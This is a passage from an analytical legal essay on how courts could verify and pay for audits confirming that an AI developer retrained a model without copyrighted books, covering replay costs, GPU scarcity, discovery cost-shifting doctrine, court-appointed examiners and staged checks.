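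The court should also ask what a quoted training cost includes. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the models they studied in detail. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. An auditor repeats only the final run, not the experiments that led to it, so checking a model costs much less than developing it.

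### Staff, storage and scarce hardware

In the hypothetical case, people will probably cost more than GPUs. Two experts who each work 300 hours at $500 an hour would charge $300,000. If the examiner also has readers check 3,000 near misses from the corpus search against the books, at five minutes each, that adds 250 hours.

Storage is a minor expense unless the model is very large. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 35 terabytes of complete checkpoints costs $700 a month. The same number of checkpoints for a model with a trillion weights would need about 5 petabytes, which would cost $100,000 a month. If the case lasts two years, storing them would cost $2.4 million, still far less than the cost of replaying a tenth of the frontier run.

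The auditor also has to find the hardware. An exact replay normally needs the original type of GPU in the original layout, and these GPUs were hard to get in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Repeating the hypothetical run would take 38 days on 64 GPUs, and repeating the frontier run would take almost five months on 100,000. Supply was still tight in November, when Nvidia said that its cloud customers were using all their GPUs, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

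An order can shorten this delay by having the auditor start before training ends. Once the developer has deposited the hashes of two neighbouring checkpoints, the auditor can replay the segment between them while the run continues. The developer could set aside part of its own cluster for this, provided the auditor controls the software on those machines.

Using its own GPUs may cost a developer less than renting them. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on energy and hardware depreciation. But a developer that is short of GPUs also loses whatever else it could have done with them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" in the filing. A company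 in that position could lose more revenue during a replay than it would have paid in rent.

Prices also change too quickly for an order to fix a dollar amount years ahead. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, in The Business Times, reports that the price of the newer B300 fell 7% in a few weeks that autumn, after US export rules left Asian data centres with spare capacity. An order could instead refer to a published benchmark, such as the daily price assessments S&P Global Energy has launched for four Nvidia GPU models, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible rental. The interruptible price may be the right one for replays, because an auditor who loses a machine can restart the segment from its checkpoint.

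### Who pays for discovery

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant information from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. The court considers the importance of the issues, the amount in controversy, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

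The party that answers a demand normally pays to do so. The Supreme Court stated this presumption in *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978), but added that a court can protect a party from undue expense, for instance by making the other side pay. Rule 26(c)(1)(B) now explicitly mentions allocating expenses. The committee that added those words in 2015 said it didn't want cost-shifting to become common.

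Rule 26(b)(2)(B) excuses a party from producing electronic information that it can't reach without undue burden or cost. The party must identify the source and, if challenged, prove the burden. The court can still order production for good cause, and can attach conditions such as payment. A developer might invoke this rule if it had moved its checkpoints to an archive that takes weeks to restore. That would be harder if it had moved them after learning about the dispute.

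*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) gave courts a widely used test for shifting discovery costs from one party to the other. Laura Zubulake, a trader, sued the bank for sex discrimination and wanted emails that existed mainly on backup tapes. The judge listed seven factors, giving the most weight to how narrowly the request is tailored to relevant information and whether that information is available elsewhere. The others are the cost compared with the amount in dispute, the cost compared with each party's resources, each party's ability and incentive to control the cost, the importance of the issues, and the benefit to each party.

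The judge wanted to apply these factors to evidence rather than guesses, so she made UBS pay to restore five tapes that Zubulake chose. The sample cost about $19,000, including legal review, and produced some 600 relevant emails. Restoring and searching the remaining tapes would cost an estimated $166,000, about the same as repeating the hypothetical run. The judge ordered Zubulake to pay a quarter of that estimated cost and UBS to pay the rest, plus the full cost of its lawyers' review of the emails.

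Under these rules, the authors would probably have to pay for a replay themselves unless a specific order said otherwise. The presumption covers the cost of producing the training transcript, but parties usually pay their own experts to analyse what they receive. Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, so the authors could ask to test the checkpoints and the code, but the rule doesn't clearly require the developer to lend them 256 GPUs for a week and a half.

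Parties to a copyright suit who hire their own expert witnesses might not get the money back even if they win. In *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the "full costs" a court can award under the Copyright Act don't include those experts' fees. Federal law does allow recovery of fees for court-appointed experts.

### Once the court has ordered a remedy

The discovery rules fit a compliance dispute imperfectly. Rule 26 covers information relevant to a claim or defence, but by the time the developer retrains, the court has decided the claims or the parties have settled them. The court then relies mainly on its power to enforce its own orders. In *California Department of Social Services v. Leavitt* (2008), a federal appeals court held that plaintiffs should get discovery if they raise significant questions about whether the defendant is complying. This could be difficult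 for the authors, who may need the training transcript to find a reason for suspicion.

The authors would also have to meet a high standard of proof, because a party that asks a court to hold someone in civil contempt must generally prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence. If the order requires only retraining without the books, the authors have to uncover a breach, prove it and pay for the investigation.

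The court can avoid this by making verification part of the remedy. The order could require the developer to deposit its dataset manifest, train deterministically, keep the checkpoints, and pay for a specified number of replays. Proportionality would still matter, because under *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979) an injunction should burden the defendant no more than is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. But the parties would argue about it once, before training, and the developer could plan the run around the requirements. If the developer then failed to carry out the checks, Rule 70 would let the court appoint someone else to do them at the developer's expense.

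A court has less power when the parties settle. They have to negotiate the checks and who pays for them, and a federal court generally can't enforce the agreement later unless it kept jurisdiction or has another basis for it. Authors who settle for a promise to retrain should therefore insist on both inspection terms and the court's continuing jurisdiction.

### The case for charging the developer

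A developer that has lost a copyright case created the need for retraining, so it seems unfair to make the authors who sued pay to check that it complied. The developer also has nearly all the information needed for that check. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 were released without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models.

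The developer also controls much of the cost. Before the run, it can choose to use deterministic kernels and save complete checkpoints, which cost little compared with training. If it doesn't, the auditor has to measure honest errors, defend a tolerance and investigate every ambiguous mismatch. Under the *Zubulake* factors, this is a strong reason to charge the developer, because a party that can save both sides money should have an incentive to do so.

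The developer can also usually afford to pay for the reproduction. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's filing shows $8.95 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.29 billion. Smaller developers have much less. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's computing costs for research and development at $141 million over a year, but repeating the hypothetical run in full would still add only about 0.1% to that amount.

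In the hypothetical case, the developer would struggle to argue that this cost is disproportionate. The *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,100 per book. At that rate, the 200,000 books are worth $620 million, so even the highest estimate of the cost of repeating the run is less than 0.1% of the value at stake.

### The case against a complete repeat

If the list is short, however, a complete repeat can cost more than the books are worth. Twenty books at the *Bartz* rate are worth $62,000, less than half the cost of repeating even the hypothetical run. A complete repeat of the frontier run would cost $950 million, more than all 200,000 books are worth. Replaying a tenth of it would cost about 15% of their value, which a court might accept if it had some reason to doubt the developer.

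These comparisons leave out the court's interest in having its orders obeyed, which doesn't depend on the price of a book. But repeating the training in full always costs about as much as the training itself, so an order that requires it roughly doubles the cost of the remedy. For a frontier developer, this could amount to a second penalty that no judge intended. Building the checks into the original run, as Liu and Sharma's attesting program does, may be cheaper.

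Repeating the run also exposes trade secrets, because the auditor needs the developer's code, settings, data mix and data order. Together these reflect the results of all the experiments that led to the final run. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. If OpenAI's final runs took only a tenth of its research computing in 2024, someone who copied its methods could save much of the other nine tenths. A leak could therefore hurt the developer much more than paying for the GPUs would.

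Authors who pay nothing also have no reason to limit their demands. They could insist on replaying all 500 segments to pressure the developer, even if they never expected to find a book. A fair court order would make the developer pay for the records, the corpus search and a fixed number of replays, and let the authors buy more. If the extra replays found undeclared data, the developer would reimburse the authors. This would work for the hypothetical run, where each additional segment costs about $320 in GPU time. One segment of the frontier run costs $1.9 million, which few groups of authors could pay in advance, so the court itself would have to decide how many replays are reasonable.

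### A neutral examiner

If each side hires its own expert, the developer must reveal its secrets twice and someone may have to pay for two replays. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, the court can instead appoint its own expert. It can ask the parties for names, and either side can question the expert under oath and call another expert in reply. In most civil cases, the court decides how the parties split the expert's fee, and can later charge it to the loser with the other costs.

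A special master under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 has a wider role. A court can appoint one for post-trial matters that no available judge can handle effectively and in time, and the master can run proceedings, settle disputes over access and recommend findings. A replay would raise dozens of small questions, such as whether a crashed machine excuses a missing checkpoint, and a master could decide them faster than a judge with a full docket.

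Rule 53 also gives better guidance on payment. The court must consider the amount in dispute, the parties' means, and how far one party is more responsible than the others for the need to appoint a master. A developer found to have infringed copyright and then kept poor training records would probably pay most of the fee. The court can change an interim division to reflect its decision on the merits.

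The hypothetical case might need both an expert to carry out the replays and a master to decide what a mismatch means. For a list of 20 books, a court-appointed expert who reports directly to a magistrate judge should be enough. Either way, the developer should pay through the court, so that the examiner doesn't depend on the company for future work.

### Inspection orders in current cases

Courts have already let copyright plaintiffs examine training data, mainly in cases against OpenAI. In 2024, a federal magistrate judge in California approved an agreement that let authors inspect the company's data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reports that the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and that the company had never let outsiders see its training data before.

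The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) sets out a similar arrangement. It covers data Microsoft holds that was used for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. The New York Times and other publishers must give five days' notice of an inspection. They work on a secured laptop and can't bring in phones or storage devices. Microsoft may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies anything.

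Several of its terms would suit a retraining dispute. With notice, Microsoft must make reasonable efforts to keep the data available around the clock for automated searches. The publishers can have their own software and files installed, so the authors in the hypothetical case could bring reference copies of the books. The publishers' notes can include match scores and file names, but no training data. To quote a passage in court, they save it in a special folder, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object that the request is excessive or unjustified.

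The costs follow the usual presumption. Microsoft provides the room, the laptop, basic search tools and technical support, while the publishers pay for any additional software. The protocol doesn't cover experts' fees, so each side presumably pays its own experts.

A retraining order would need to change some of these terms. A laptop can't replay a segment of 4 billion tokens, and even the search index for the hypothetical corpus is 14 terabytes. Microsoft also reserved the right to update the data if it found more. That makes sense in discovery, where late data is better than none, but in a retraining dispute the examiner has to search exactly the data the developer committed to before the run. Any later addition should count as a discrepancy for the developer to explain.

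Courts have also protected facts about the data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which the court let OpenAI keep even the size and technical specifications of one dataset secret. The court also had the parties file their security protocol under seal. A court could treat a training transcript the same way and publish only the number of segments replayed and the results.

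*Proposed Order re* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerns a sample of ChatGPT conversations. The court had wondered whether people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete their conversations, which could make the surviving ones unrepresentative. A sample can test such a suspicion before anyone has to search the whole collection. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris sees the court's orders as a chance for companies to propose their own proportionate arrangements. A developer facing retraining would be wise to do the same, because it knows better than the judge which checks its systems can support.

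### Starting with cheap checks

An examiner could limit the cost of verification by adapting the approach taken to the five backup tapes in *Zubulake*, starting with cheap checks and moving to more expensive ones only if something fails. For the hypothetical run, the examiner would first recompute the hashes, search the corpus and inspect the lineage records, then run the statistical tests on the checkpoints, then replay 50 segments. The examiner would repeat the whole run only if a replay failed.

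This plan has a serious weakness if the examiner runs each check only when the previous one fails. Undeclared data will pass the corpus search and may pass the statistical tests, so the examiner should replay some randomly chosen segments even if all the cheaper checks pass.

The plan's 50 replays work well against large-scale cheating. If replay is exact and the developer used the books in every segment, a single replay, costing about $320, would expose it. All 50 replays would probably miss a single hidden book, and nothing would then trigger a complete repeat. A developer has little to gain from hiding one book, so such a breach is more likely to be an accident, but it would still violate a "no bad bytes" order.

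A complete repeat is most useful when the cheaper checks have found nothing, because only a complete repeat can rule out undeclared data in the segments that nobody replayed. If an early replay reveals a listed book in the training data, it has already proved a breach of a strict order, and replaying the other segments would only show how serious the breach is. For the hypothetical run, the court could order a complete repeat from the start, since $160,000 may be less than the lawyers would charge to argue about whether it is necessary.

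That isn't realistic for the frontier run, where staging is needed but false alarms are a bigger problem. Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a very large run. If these were spread evenly over 500 segments, an auditor who replayed 50 segments would encounter about 10 to 100 errors. If any mismatch triggered a complete repeat, practically every honest frontier developer would have to pay $950 million.

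A mismatch should therefore lead to a closer look at the same segment. The examiner can rerun the segment on other machines for $1.9 million and compare intermediate hashes to find the step where the results first differ. If each segment has 1,000 steps, repeating that step costs about $1,900. If the examiner finds no sign of a hardware fault, the developer would have to explain the step and pay for replays of more segments.

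The order should also specify what happens if a checkpoint is missing, because a training segment cannot be replayed without its starting checkpoint. Under Rule 37(e), a court can presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, which is hard to prove. A retraining order could treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check and require the developer to retrain from the last complete checkpoint at its own expense.
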